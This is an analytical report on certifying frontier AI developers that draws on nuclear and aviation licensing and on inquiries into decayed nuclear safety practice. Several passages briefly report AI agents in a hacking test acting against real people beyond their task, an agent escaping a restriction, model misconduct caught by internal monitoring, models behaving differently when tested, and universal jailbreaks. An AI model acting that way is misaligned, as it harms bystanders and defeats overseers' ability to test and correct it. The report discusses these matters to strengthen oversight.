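Capability scores may not carry over to real work either. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons inferred from benchmarks with data on how AI performs inside OpenAI and Google. Naam calculated that, at an 80% success rate, the benchmark figures were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times for Google. This is one commentator's estimate, and it depends on converting one kind of score into another, but its direction suggests that benchmarks can exaggerate practical ability even while poor elicitation hides some of it.

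### Versions that change after the test

Claude Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and the estimated time horizon rose from about 5 hours to about 12. A certificate for Opus 4.5 would have been little evidence about Opus 4.6. Academic testing is even slower. In the median paper that Gringras and Salahshoor examined, the models were already behind the best public model when researchers tested them, by about 1.3 times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 on a general index of capability. This gap was growing.

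Testing sometimes has to stop. In August 2026 AISI disclosed that AI agents in one of its hacking tests had acted against real people, well outside their task. It paused its highest-risk tests of this kind. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced on 1 October that most evaluation work could resume.

Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors should state the conditions under which each finding holds, and that the finding should lapse automatically when those conditions are no longer met. A model certificate could likewise expire when the weights, filters or tools change. But outsiders cannot see most such changes, so the certifier would have to trust the developer to report them, or inspect the developer to check that it does.

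### What tests do establish

If a model completes a dangerous task without cheating, it can do that task. Better elicitation could only show more ability, so tests are much better grounds for refusing a certificate than for granting one.

Tests also measure how hard it is to defeat a safeguard by known methods. AISI's testers look for "universal jailbreaks", general ways round a model's safety rules. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the time they needed to find one rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly a 40-fold improvement. They still found some weakness in every system they tested. A buyer can conclude that casual misuse has become harder but that a determined, skilled attacker will probably still succeed.

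Comparisons between models are more reliable than absolute figures. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a forum post with published code, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis while allowing for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. A systematic error in those human times could move a model's time horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling rate changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An error that multiplies all the horizons by the same factor doesn't change their ratios, so a tester can be quite wrong about how capable two models are and still be right about which is ahead. The trend could also change if METR gave harder tasks to stronger people, a bias that remains untested.

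Tests can also show where a model is weak. Newsroom America reports that, in METR's November update, models kept improving on tasks with answers that a computer can check, but did worse on tasks that need judgement. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful. This finding is more informative than one overall score for anyone worried about AI taking over AI research.

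A large enough test can set an upper limit on how often a model fails in ordinary use. If a tester runs 3,000 independent trials that resemble real use and sees no failures, the true failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000, with 95% confidence. Even within that limit, a model that holds a million conversations a day could fail nearly a thousand times a day. The limit also doesn't apply to attacks, because attackers deliberately search for the rare inputs that cause failures.

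The premise therefore holds in its modest form. Nobody can fully check that a frontier model is safe, especially against misuse by skilled attackers or dangers that no one has thought to test for. Tests still provide useful evidence. A certifier could honestly state that a specific version, with specific safeguards, withstood attacks by a competent team for a stated number of hours, and could refuse to certify a model that did worse than its predecessor.

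### The same tests inside the company

Certifying the developer does not avoid these difficulties, because much of a developer's safety process consists of running the same tests. Staff mostly find out whether a dangerous capability has appeared by evaluating the model. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) therefore grades developers on elicitation. It gave one framework 75% for justifying its methods against the resources of likely attackers, and called for more detail on matters such as the computing power used for extra training. An auditor can confirm that the staff ran the tests and acted on the results. But if the tests missed a capability, a company that followed its process perfectly would miss it too, so good practice does not guarantee safe models.

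Evaluators with inside access can still be unsure what the evidence means. When METR assessed AI's effect on research at Anthropic, much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic's own researchers were uncertain too.

Access to a developer's internal systems helps evaluators answer questions that they cannot answer by testing the finished model. METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had caught Sol's misconduct, by extensively monitoring the model's internal use, and had told METR about it. If a later model seemed to misbehave less, training might have improved it, or OpenAI's monitoring might have stopped catching the misconduct. METR thinks evaluators could not tell which from a traditional pre-release evaluation, because they would need deep access of this kind.

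## Rules of existing regimes: how nuclear operators and aviation firms are approved

Nuclear and aviation regulators already have the kind of access inside companies that METR would like. They read internal records and interview staff, and American nuclear inspectors work at the plants. Nuclear and aviation rules show what a regulator can require of a company when certifying it as an organisation, and how much the regulator must still learn about the reactor or aircraft.

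### The British site licence

A company can apply for a British site licence before it can run a reactor. According to ONR, it needs a core of competent staff when it applies and a credible plan for acquiring the rest. An applicant with a parent company must show that it will itself be the "controlling mind" on the site, with its own authority over safety. Any applicant must employ enough experts of its own to specify, supervise and judge its contractors' work. A permanent group of staff, the design authority, must understand the reactor's design and control every change to it.

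The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) may ask for a period of shadow working, in which the applicant runs itself as if it already held the licence. ONR reviews how the arrangements perform, and the applicant can revise them and try again. This gives ONR some evidence of how the applicant works in practice before it decides. The evidence is limited because staff know the licence depends on their behaviour and may act differently as a result, as a model may when it recognises a test.

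A licensee must then meet 36 standard conditions, which ONR's *Licence condition handbook* (2017) reproduces. Most require the licensee to "make and implement adequate arrangements" for some purpose, such as training or maintenance. The licensee writes its own procedures, but ONR can choose to approve any part of them, and the licensee may not alter an approved part without permission. Because the licensee must also implement its arrangements, it is in breach if its staff ignore the procedures, even if the procedures themselves are excellent.

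More specific conditions require the company to have a nuclear safety committee of at least seven people, including someone independent of its operations. A meeting only counts if an independent member attends, and the company must send ONR a full record of each meeting within 14 days. If the company intends to reject the committee's advice, it must tell ONR and give its reasons. ONR can also order the company to shut down any plant or process, and the company can't restart it without ONR's consent.

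Condition 36, on organisational capability, is the most relevant to AI developers. It requires the company to have enough money and staff to operate safely, and to assess a reorganisation much as engineers assess a change to the plant. The company must classify each proposed change to its structure or resources by its importance for safety, and document why the change is safe. ONR can order the company to halt a change. A similar condition for a frontier developer might cover the closure of a safety team, or a change to the board that removes the members who understand the risks.

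ONR's *LC 36*, a guide for inspectors, explains how they check whether a company has the people and resources to operate safely. The company keeps a "nuclear baseline", a record of the posts and skills that safety requires. Inspectors ask whether the people in those posts can realistically do the work, since they may be overstretched or unqualified. They interview directors, managers and ordinary workers. They don't normally audit the finances, but they look for signs that money is short, such as delayed maintenance or unfunded improvements. They also sample the company's register of changes and watch for "salami slicing", in which managers carry out a large reorganisation as a series of small changes that each look harmless.

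After this single decision about the organisation, ONR makes several about the reactor before the company may start it. ONR sets hold points, stages that the company may not pass without permission. These typically come before the first safety-related concrete is poured, before commissioning, when fuel may arrive, and before the first chain reaction. At each one, the company submits a safety case, a documented argument that the next activity is safe, and ONR assesses it.

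### The American operating licence

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) assesses both the plant and the company. Under the federal rules on eCFR, it must find reasonable assurance that the plant can operate without endangering public health and safety. It must also find that the applicant is technically qualified and, unless it is an electric utility, financially qualified. The newer Part 53 licensing route, also on eCFR, keeps both requirements.

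"Technically qualified" is vague, and much of the detail on how the company must work comes from *Appendix B to Part 50*, which dates from 1970. It sets 18 criteria for quality assurance, meaning the planned actions that give adequate confidence that equipment will work in service. Carrying out the resulting programme is a condition of every reactor operating licence, according to the edition of the rules on govinfo (2016).

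Several criteria concern who checks whom. Someone other than the original designer must verify a design, though both may work for the same company. Inspectors may not inspect their own work, and auditors may not audit areas for which they are directly responsible. Quality staff must report to managers senior enough to protect them from pressure over cost and schedule. When something significant goes wrong, the company must fix the fault, find its cause and prevent it from happening again.

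The reasoning in Criterion X is similar to the argument for certifying AI developers. If inspecting a product is impossible or disadvantageous, the company must monitor the methods, equipment and people that make it. If neither inspection nor monitoring is adequate alone, the company must do both.

Welding shows why checking a process can work when the finished product can't be fully tested. A weld tested to destruction can't be used in a reactor, so before the job starts, engineers make sample welds by the same procedure and pull or bend them until they fail. Welders qualify by similar tests. Watching a qualified welder follow a qualified procedure is good evidence about the weld because engineers have already tested welds made that way. Nobody has shown that a particular way of training frontier models reliably makes them safe, so watching a developer follow its procedure is much weaker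 evidence about its models.

The NRC may soon relax these requirements. Its 2026 proposed rule, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, would let qualifying applicants use a shorter set of criteria, Appendix T, instead of Appendix B. It would match requirements more closely to each component's importance for safety and end NRC oversight of some suppliers. The final rule is planned for 29 December 2026, according to a timeline from the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026).

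### Inspection after the licence

The NRC has used its present inspection system, the Reactor Oversight Process, since 2000. The previous system had a reputation for being inconsistent and highly subjective, according to *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (King, 2026). The present system covers seven areas, called cornerstones, which include preventing events that could start an accident, keeping safety systems ready and protecting the plant from sabotage. Inspectors check each area at every plant, and the NRC also tracks numerical indicators.

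The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) bases at least two resident inspectors at each site. Including visits by specialists, the basic inspection programme took 2,012 hours a year at a typical site with two reactors, roughly one person's working year. The NRC grades each finding by its significance: Green for very low, White for low to moderate, Yellow for substantial and Red for high. It then uses a table called the Action Matrix to set the level of oversight based on the results, inspecting plants more if they perform worse.

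Keeping inspectors on site seems to matter. In *Recommendations for Revising the Reactor Oversight Process*, Gavrilas (2025) reviewed the 84 findings above Green from 2015 to 2024. About 65% came to light by themselves, through follow-up of events, or in resident inspectors' annual samples of how plants handle problems. The rest came from inspections of security, emergency preparedness and radiation safety. An auditor who visited only on a fixed schedule would probably have missed many of them.

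On 25 March 2026 the commissioners approved a leaner programme. Together with related changes, it cuts basic inspection hours by 38%, according to NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*. The NRC directed its staff to conduct a 175-hour engineering inspection every three years instead of every year. By 2028 it will also phase out the security drills it leads, and plants will then run their own while the NRC observes (Nuclear News, *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs*, 2026).

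King bases the case for the cuts on the industry's record. Over 25 years, the annual number of "accident sequence precursors", events or equipment failures that bring a plant measurably closer to an accident, fell by about 60%. Since 2020, plants have had roughly half as many sudden reactor shutdowns a year as in the programme's first five years. Findings above Green also fell, but the NRC had changed some of its thresholds for security findings, so this is weaker evidence than the fall in shutdowns, which leave little room for interpretation.

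Penalties can discourage a company from looking for its own failures. Under another change, a White finding no longer counts towards heavier oversight if the plant found the problem itself, although inspectors still check the repair. Gavrilas expected this to encourage plants to look for problems, but acknowledged that it could also hide a decline. The commissioners approved the change in January 2026, along with a rule that several White findings no longer add up to a higher level of oversight.

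### Measuring safety culture

Most proposals to certify AI developers would include safety culture in the assessment. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has been trying to track safety culture at nuclear plants since its commissioners asked for this in 2004, two years after severe corrosion was found at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio.

When an inspector from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) finds a fault, they also record its likely underlying cause. Until recently, they chose the cause from 23 categories. Fourteen concerned human performance, six concerned how the plant finds and fixes problems, and three concerned whether workers feel free to raise concerns. If six findings within a year fell into the same category, the NRC identified a "theme". If the theme lasted for three consecutive assessment periods, the NRC could declare a formal issue.

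The results depend heavily on the threshold. Gavrilas reports that plants reached the threshold for a single category only six times after 2015. Under the earlier threshold of four findings, the staff would have counted 89 themes, half of which would have lasted for only one assessment period. The lower threshold may therefore have picked up much noise. Inspectors also had to choose one category when a fault had several causes, and they spent considerable time debating which.

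Even so, the themes were somewhat informative. An NRC review found that plants with themes were at least twice as likely as other plants to leave the best column of the Action Matrix within a year. That comparison is partly circular, because inspectors' findings feed into both measures. The same plants were nearly twice as likely to have an accident precursor, which is better evidence. But precursors are rare, so most plants with themes would still not have a precursor.

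The commissioners disagreed about what to do. In *Response Sheet*, Wright (2025) called the programme "too subjective" but wanted to keep it because no other part of the oversight process captures safety culture. Wright asked staff to look for objective measures. In *Commissioner Nieh's comments on SECY-25-0045*, Nieh (2025) advised against this because the NRC has few behavioural science resources, and added that the NRC had not designed the oversight process to predict decline. According to *Staff Requirements* (Safford, 2026), the commissioners eventually reduced the 23 categories to three and told staff to reconsider the thresholds or propose another objective method.

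After two decades, an experienced regulator with staff at every plant still has no settled measure of safety culture. A certifier that spends a few weeks at an AI company is unlikely to do better, but it could more reliably check specific practices, such as whether the company investigates its staff's warnings and who can stop a release.

### Peer review by the industry

Nieh was partly relying on industry bodies that watch safety culture more closely than the NRC does. The main one in the United States is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which the industry founded in 1979 after the Three Mile Island accident. About every two years, INPO sends each plant a team that includes experienced staff from other plants. They watch people work and compare what they see with the industry's best practice, which can be well above the legal minimum.

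INPO keeps its ratings confidential, but they still have consequences. Chief executives see how their plants compare, and the industry's mutual insurer considers the ratings when setting premiums. NRC inspectors can also review the assessments under an agreement with INPO. Confidentiality probably makes staff more candid, but it means the public learns almost nothing from a rating.

AI developers have a similar reason to police one another, since a disaster at one company could bring strict rules for all of them. But the American utilities that founded INPO mostly served separate regions and lost little by showing a visitor how they ran a reactor. AI developers compete for the same customers, and a visiting engineer from a rival could learn valuable secrets. An AI version of INPO would probably need its own permanent staff and strict limits on what those staff could disclose.

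### A design firm applies to EASA

Part 21, the EU's regulation on aircraft certification, sets out how a firm obtains a design organisation approval. For example, a firm of sixty engineers that wants to fit satellite antennas to airliners would apply to EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, with a description of its organisation and a list of the kinds of design work it wants the approval to cover.

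The firm must set up a design management system, describe it in a handbook and name the people responsible. The head of the design organisation is accountable for the whole system. The chief of the airworthiness function makes sure designs meet the requirements, and the chief of independent monitoring audits whether the firm follows its own procedures. Since 2023, Part 21 has also required a safety management element, under which the firm looks for hazards in how it works.

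A second engineer has to verify every proof of compliance before the firm relies on it. For example, if one engineer calculates that the fuselage around the antenna can carry the loads of flight, another who did not produce the calculation has to verify it. The monitoring staff check that the verifying engineers are qualified and do the checks, but they don't repeat the calculation. The firm then formally declares to EASA that the design complies.

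EASA's investigators read the handbook, interview staff and examine how the firm handles design work. The firm must correct any failings they find. If EASA is satisfied, it issues an approval whose terms list the types of work and products covered. The approval has no expiry date, but EASA continues to audit the firm and can limit, suspend or revoke the approval. The firm needs EASA's permission to make significant changes to its management system.

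The approval lets the firm decide whether a change to an aircraft is minor or major and approve the minor ones itself. A new bracket for a cabin light might be minor. Fitting the antenna is major because it means cutting into the pressurised fuselage, so the firm needs a supplemental type certificate, which approves a major change to an existing design. EASA issues that certificate for the firm's first antenna. Once the firm has a record of similar work, EASA may let it approve certain major changes and issue certain supplemental certificates itself.

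EASA divides the evidence for the antenna into parts and decides how closely to examine each one, based on how new, complex and critical the design is and how well the firm has performed in that field. It might leave a routine wiring calculation to the firm's own verifiers but examine an unusual structural repair in detail.

### Company staff who act for the FAA

In the United States, the FAA can grant a company an Organization Designation Authorization (ODA). The company sets up a unit of its own employees, who examine designs or products and make official findings on the FAA's behalf. For example, a member of the unit may compare a colleague's test report on a new seat with the airworthiness standard and formally find that the seat complies. Members of the unit represent the government, but the company applying for approval pays their salaries. In Europe, an approved firm uses its own privileges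 rather than acting for the regulator.

To qualify, the company needs suitable staff and facilities, and experience with FAA procedures. It works from a manual that the FAA approves, and the manual and the authorisation specify which findings the unit may make. Under a 2020 law, the FAA must also approve each new member of the unit. The company must give members enough authority to do the work and protect them from conflicting duties and interference. The FAA supervises the unit and can withdraw the delegation at any time.

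Delegating certification work to a company's own employees lets a regulator use expertise that it couldn't afford to duplicate. But it depends on those employees being willing to rule against their employer when a delay would be expensive, and Boeing's record shows how hard it can be to protect that independence. The FAA itself still issues the type certificate for a new aircraft design.

### Approval of the organisation as well as the product

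All four arrangements combine a judgement about the organisation with one about the product.

| Regime | Judgement about the organisation | Judgement about the product | What confidence in the organisation changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| British nuclear | Capable of holding a site licence | Safety case at each hold point | How much evidence, such as shadow working, ONR wants for later changes |
| American nuclear | Technically qualified, with a quality-assurance programme | Safety analysis of the plant | How much inspection the plant receives |
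| European aircraft design | Design organisation approval | Type certificate or supplemental certificate | Which changes the firm approves, and how much of its proof EASA checks |
| American ODA | Authorisation to act for the FAA | Type certificate from the FAA | Which findings company staff make |

All of these regimes require evidence that the reactor or aircraft is safe, and a company cannot substitute good organisation for that evidence. When a regulator trusts a company, it relies on more of the company's own checking. Nuclear power and aviation are therefore precedents for certifying AI developers in addition to their models, not instead of them.

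Minor changes that a European firm approves alone come closest to an exception. EASA may never look at them, so it relies on the firm. But the aircraft already has a type certificate, detailed standards apply, and a change counts as minor only if it has no appreciable effect on airworthiness. An AI regulator could similarly let a trusted developer make small updates to a model that the regulator had already accepted. The regulator would first need a sound way to accept the model and to tell small updates from large ones.

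### Conditions that frontier AI lacks

These regimes work partly because engineers agree on how to show that a design is safe. European and American rules require an airliner's structure to withstand one and a half times the greatest load expected in service. Engineers can calculate whether a wing will do so, then build one and bend it to check. A test can also settle disagreements between the firm and the regulator. Frontier models have no comparable safety margin, and METR could not robustly measure GPT-5.6 Sol's abilities.

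Operating experience helps regulators decide how far to trust a firm. People use AI developers' models on an enormous scale, which reveals common failures quickly but reveals less about rare disasters. NRC analysts have modelled how one failure at a nuclear plant leads to another, so they can identify accident precursors and estimate how much closer an event brought a plant to core damage. Nobody can calculate how close an AI agent came to causing a catastrophe when it escaped a restriction, so a regulator can't tell whether fewer incidents justify fewer inspections.

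Reactors and aircraft also change slowly. ONR expects that a power reactor may run for 60 years or more, and an aircraft design can stay in production for decades, so a lesson from one year usually applies in the next. Claude Opus 4.6 followed its predecessor by two and a half months. At that pace, a developer would release about fourteen models in the three years between NRC engineering inspections. Some lessons about the company, such as whether managers listen to bad news, would carry over, but evidence about the models would go out of date much sooner.

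A regulator must be able to judge the evidence it sees. ONR and the NRC employ specialists who can challenge a safety analysis, and both charge the companies for much of that work. An AI regulator could charge developers in the same way, but it would have to recruit from a small group of experts whom developers also want to hire. METR and the UK's AISI already have staff who can question a developer's evidence, but neither organisation can refuse a licence.

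Requiring all these conditions before licensing any AI developer would be too strict. Britain began licensing reactors in the early 1960s and the United States adopted Appendix B in 1970, when both had far less operating experience than they have now. Regulators made up for some of their ignorance with caution, for example by preferring sites with few people nearby. A developer can take a similar precaution by first releasing a new model to a small group of users, but this protects the public only if the model stays under the developer's control.

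## Case reports: nuclear licensees whose safety practice decayed

Inquiries into two American and three Japanese companies describe how licensed nuclear operators departed from the practices set out in regulations, in some cases for more than a decade, while regulators let them continue operating.

### Davis-Besse and its good ratings

In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found a hole the size of a pineapple in the lid of the reactor vessel, the steel container that holds the nuclear fuel and its cooling water. Acid had eaten through six inches of steel and exposed a thin inner lining, which had begun to bulge and crack. If the lining had burst, the reactor would have lost cooling water, and if the back-up systems had also failed, the fuel would probably have melted. *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), by Congress's audit office, the GAO, cites a preliminary estimate by the Nuclear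 Regulatory Commission (NRC) that the lid could have lasted another 2 to 13 months.

The acid came from the cooling water, which contains boric acid to help control the nuclear reaction. Tubes called nozzles pass through the lid, and three of them had cracked. The licence allowed no leakage through the vessel or its nozzles, and the operator had to shut down within 36 hours of finding any. Leakage from unidentified sources could not exceed one gallon a minute. FirstEnergy, which owned the plant, later calculated that the nozzle beside the hole had leaked about 0.025 gallons a minute, one-fortieth of that limit. This leak breached the licence, but the plant's measurements were too crude to detect it.

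Other signs were easier to see. Before 1998, staff seldom had to clean boric acid off the air coolers in the reactor building, but they did so 28 times between late 1998 and May 2001. Radiation monitor filters, which normally lasted a month, clogged hundreds of times, and some contained rust. FirstEnergy made cleaning the coolers a routine maintenance job, though the buildup was a warning sign.

The NRC's resident inspectors knew about the leakage, the acid and the rust. A FirstEnergy official recalled showing one of them photographs of rust-coloured acid on the lid in 2000. The inspector did not remember this, but told GAO that he would not have thought the photographs significant and would have assumed that FirstEnergy would clean the lid before restarting the reactor. FirstEnergy recorded that its staff had cleaned the lid, but they had run out of time and left some of the acid in place.

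From the start of the Reactor Oversight Process in 2000 until workers found the hole, Davis-Besse received only Green ratings, the best available. The NRC had considered FirstEnergy a good performer under the previous system too. Good performers got less attention, and the short-staffed regional office sent its people to plants with worse records. The good ratings therefore made it less likely that anyone would find evidence that they were wrong.

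The NRC had also examined the company's programme for preventing this kind of corrosion, and accepted it in 1990. In 1999, after acid had damaged bolts on a valve, the NRC cited FirstEnergy for a violation and approved a plan of improvements, but never checked whether the company completed them. The next year it dropped the inspection procedure for such programmes, which inspectors had rarely had time to use. According to the NRC brochure *Davis-Besse Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Degradation*, the industry and the NRC had agreed in 1993 that extensive corrosion was unlikely because operators would detect the leaks first, which may explain this lack of urgency.

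### A seven-week delay

In spring 2001, a plant in South Carolina found large cracks around its nozzles. The NRC asked the operators of similar reactors to inspect their nozzles by the end of the year or explain why they could safely wait. FirstEnergy wanted to wait until it refuelled at the end of March 2002, because an inspection meant shutting the reactor down.

The NRC had good reason to refuse. All six other reactors from the same manufacturer had cracked, leaking nozzles. NRC staff concluded in September that Davis-Besse failed to meet four of the agency's five safety principles, and drafted an order to shut it down. But the NRC believed it needed direct proof of a leak to issue the order, and it could not get that proof while the reactor was running. It compromised on a shutdown in mid-February.

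GAO reconstructed the risk estimate behind this decision. The NRC put the chance that a nozzle would break and cause a serious loss of water at 1 in 50 a year, and the chance that such a loss would damage the core at 1 in 370. Multiplied together, these give an added risk of core damage of about 1 in 18,500 a year. The plant's normal estimated risk was between 1 in 25,000 and 1 in 15,000, so the cracks roughly doubled it. Under its guidance, the NRC would normally reject a licence change that added more than 1 in 100,000. Officials considered the risk acceptable because it would last only seven weeks, but GAO's consultants noted that the estimate left out corrosion and included no margin of error.

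A US Energy Department summary, *Lessons-Learned from Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*, says that workers found the hole "by chance" while repairing a nozzle. That phrase slightly understates the role of the NRC, whose request had led to the inspection, although nobody was looking for a hole.

The reactor stayed shut for two years. FirstEnergy installed a new lid, replaced the plant's managers and spent about $640 million in all, more than half of it on replacement electricity. In 2005 the NRC fined the company $5.45 million, the agency's largest fine up to then. In 2006 FirstEnergy agreed to pay $28 million to settle a criminal case and admitted that employees had misled the NRC.

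NRC (2004) complained to GAO that GAO's draft report was unbalanced, and argued that a regulator has to rely heavily on companies for complete and accurate information. The false cleaning records support that defence, but it doesn't explain why the NRC gave so little weight to the leak rates, clogged filters and rust, which it already knew about.

### Millstone's routine exception

Several years earlier, an engineer had exposed a different gap at the Millstone plant in Connecticut. When a reactor stops for refuelling, staff move hot used fuel into a pool of water. The safety analysis behind the licence for Millstone's Unit 1 assumed that a normal refuelling would move about a third of the fuel, after a set period of cooling. The operator, Northeast Utilities, had routinely moved all the fuel for around two decades, sometimes before the cooling period was over. This shortened the stop, during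 which the plant earned nothing.

George Galatis, an engineer at the company, noticed the discrepancy in 1992. His managers resisted for more than a year, so he took it to the NRC, and in August 1995 he joined a public petition against the company. The NRC's Inspector General then found that agency staff had known about the practice without treating it as a breach. The NRC amended the licence in November 1995 to permit the practice, so it may not have been very dangerous.

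The dispute led to more serious discoveries. In many places the plant no longer matched the documents on which its licence was based, and a 1996 NRC review found that managers did not tolerate dissent. By the end of March 1996 all three reactors were out of service, and the NRC ruled that none could restart without a vote of its commissioners. It ordered the company to hire outside teams to check the repairs and to oversee how the company treated employees who raised concerns. Unit 3 restarted in 1998 and Unit 2 in 1999, but Unit 1 never ran again.

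Millstone is the clearest example of drift among these cases. The requirements were specific, and for years no one had to falsify anything. Staff had made the exception so often that it seemed normal to them and to the inspectors who watched them.

### Buckets at Tokaimura

JCO, a Japanese company, held a licence to process uranium for nuclear fuel at Tokaimura, north-east of Tokyo. Too much enriched uranium in a compact space can start a chain reaction. The licensed procedure prevented this by limiting each batch to 2.4 kilograms and by using tall, narrow vessels, from which neutrons escape too easily to sustain a reaction. Staff found it quicker to dissolve the uranium in steel buckets. In the mid-1990s JCO wrote the buckets into its manual without asking the government.

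On 30 September 1999, workers took a further shortcut that even the manual did not allow. They poured bucket after bucket into a wide tank until it held about 16 kilograms of uranium, nearly seven times the limit. This started a chain reaction that lasted about 20 hours. Two workers died of radiation exposure, and the authorities told about 310,000 people to stay indoors.

A year earlier, an auditor comparing JCO's work with its manual might have found nothing wrong, because the company had changed the manual to fit the work. A certificate that an AI developer follows its own safety framework would have the same weakness if the developer could rewrite the framework without outside approval. Britain's nuclear regulator, ONR, guards against this through its power to approve particular procedures.

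Japanese law at the time required periodic inspections at reactors but not at fuel plants. After the accident, parliament extended the requirement to fuel plants and gave nuclear workers a legal route for reporting violations to the government. The government revoked JCO's licence in 2000, and a court later convicted six JCO employees.

### TEPCO and the regulator

In July 2000, an inspector who had worked for General Electric at the Fukushima Daiichi plant told the Japanese government that the plant's operator, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had hidden cracks in a reactor component. The government took two years to make the matter public, and in the meantime gave TEPCO the inspector's name. In August 2002, the nuclear regulator announced 29 suspected cases of falsified inspection records at 13 of TEPCO's 17 reactors, dating back to the 1980s.

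The requirements were partly to blame. Until 2003, Japan had no standard for how much cracking a reactor could safely tolerate in service, so an operator that reported a minor crack risked a long shutdown. But TEPCO also deceived inspectors in a way that no sensible standard could excuse. At Fukushima Daiichi's Unit 1, staff secretly pumped air into the containment, the shell meant to keep radioactive material in, so that it would pass an official leak test.

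TEPCO's president and chairman resigned, and by April 2003 the company had shut down all 17 of its reactors for inspection. In 2007, when the government told utilities to check their records again, TEPCO reported about 200 falsifications from between 1977 and 2002, including some that the earlier inquiry had missed.

In March 2011 a tsunami cut the power to Fukushima Daiichi, and three reactors melted down. A commission appointed by the Diet, Japan's parliament, concluded in 2012 that the disaster was man-made. Both TEPCO, the plant's operator, and its regulator had known since 2006 that a tsunami higher than the site could cause a total loss of power, but the regulator had let TEPCO put off protective measures. The commission described the regulator as captured, meaning that it had come to serve the industry it supervised.

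### Hamaoka under the reformed regulator

Japan replaced the captured regulator in 2012 with the more independent Nuclear Regulation Authority, which reviewed every reactor against stricter standards before allowing it to restart. The Hamaoka plant, about 200 kilometres west of Tokyo, is a good test of that reform because it stands where geologists expect a very large earthquake. Its owner, Chubu Electric, shut the reactors down in 2011 at the government's request and applied in 2014 and 2015 to restart two of them.

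A nuclear plant has to withstand the strongest earthquake shaking plausible at its site. Chubu told the authority that it had simulated 20 sets of seismic waves under different conditions and picked the one closest to the average. According to Xinhua's *Investigation confirms data fraud by Japanese nuclear plant operator* (2026), Chubu employees had picked the wave they wanted first, then chosen the other 19 to make it look average. NEI Magazine reports that a contractor selected favourable data from more than 1,000 data points, and in some cases from nearly 30,000.

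This kind of fraud is hard to detect from the application because the 20 waves agree with one another and their average is calculated correctly. A reviewer would need to see the discarded waves to detect it. An AI developer could mislead an auditor in the same way by submitting only 20 of 1,000 test runs, so the auditor would need to see every run or choose the sample itself.

In September 2023 the authority approved the company's estimate of 1,200 gal, an acceleration slightly greater than that due to gravity, as ARY News' *Japan nuclear plant operator may have underestimated quake risks* reports. The fraud had begun by about 2012, according to World Nuclear News' *Chubu withdraws restart applications for Hamaoka units* (2026), and senior managers had dismissed internal warnings in 2019 and 2021. The authority learned of the fraud only through a tip-off in February 2025.

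Chubu kept up the deception after the authority began hearings in May 2025, gathering and rewriting data that affected 69 of the 225 data sets under investigation. Visiting inspectors found almost no records of how staff had set the ground motions, according to Adnkronos' *Chubu Electric Submits N-Plant Data Fraud Report* (2026). A committee of outside lawyers reported in September 2026 that at least 208 of the 225 assessments involved misconduct such as false explanations or concealment. It could not judge the remaining 17 because too little documentation survived.

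The committee did not directly link the president or chairman to the manipulation. But ABC News' *Japanese utility execs resign over falsified quake safety data* (2026) reports that top managers had made an early restart a key business target and harshly reprimanded the team responsible for the application. Schedule pressure had also limited the cleaning at Davis-Besse. AI developers face a lot of schedule pressure before a release.

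Chubu withdrew its applications, and its president and chairman resigned. In October it announced a special loss of 380 billion yen (*Chubu Electric to Book 380-B.-Yen Special Loss after Data Scandal*, 2026). In November it announced disciplinary action against seven former executives and submitted an improvement plan to the government (*Chubu Electric Submits Improvement Plan over Hamaoka Scandal*, 2026). On 1 December the authority's secretariat gave the case a preliminary rating at the most serious of four levels, according to the Chinese news site 西部网 (*日本一核电站抗震数据造假被定为“最严重”级别*, 2026). The authority's commissioners still have to consider that rating.

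The fraud showed that a regulator created to correct the failures at Fukushima could spend years reviewing invented evidence. The reactors were shut throughout, so nobody was exposed to a running plant with weak earthquake protection.

### Who found the gap

| Case | How long it lasted | How it came to light | The regulator's position meanwhile | Main fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davis-Besse | At least 4 years | Chance, during an inspection the NRC had requested | Green ratings | Audit and drift; also a leak limit too loose to give warning |
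| Millstone | About 20 years | An employee | Knew of the practice and did not object | Drift |
| JCO | Several years | A fatal accident | No periodic inspections required | Drift, then too little audit |
| TEPCO's records | More than 10 years | A contractor's former inspector | Let the reactors run | Deceived audit; also no standard for cracks |
| Hamaoka | About 13 years | A tip-off | Approved the earthquake estimate | Deceived audit |

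Routine inspections uncovered none of these gaps. In three cases the regulator learned of them from people who knew the work, and at Millstone and Hamaoka staff had first raised the problems with their own managers. A certifier that speaks only to the people a company puts forward would probably miss such warnings. It would do better with its own reporting channel that employees and contractors can use safely, which TEPCO's informant did not have.

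Only Millstone and JCO are mainly cases of drift. Chubu's application was false from the start. More frequent inspections help against drift, but an auditor needs original records and the ability to repeat the company's calculations to detect fraud.

The table also makes inspectors look worse than they are, because when an inspector finds a fault early, the company fixes it and nobody commissions a major inquiry. Gavrilas's review shows that NRC inspections do find serious faults.

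### What a licence let regulators do

After each discovery, the state could keep the plant shut until the company changed, which a private certification body cannot do. The shutdown at Davis-Besse cost FirstEnergy more than a hundred times as much as the NRC's fine. Japan's nuclear regulator used the same power against TEPCO in 2021, barring it from moving fuel at its Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant because of security failings. It lifted the ban in December 2023, after more than two years of extra inspections.

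The Davis-Besse restart is the best-documented attempt to use a licence to change an organisation. The NRC's panel asked FirstEnergy to assess its own safety culture, then checked whether the company had found the causes of its failures and whether its remedies were working. In February 2004 the agency still doubted that the changes would last, which contributed to the delay in restarting the plant. When it approved the restart a month later, it required an independent assessment of the plant's safety culture every year for five years.

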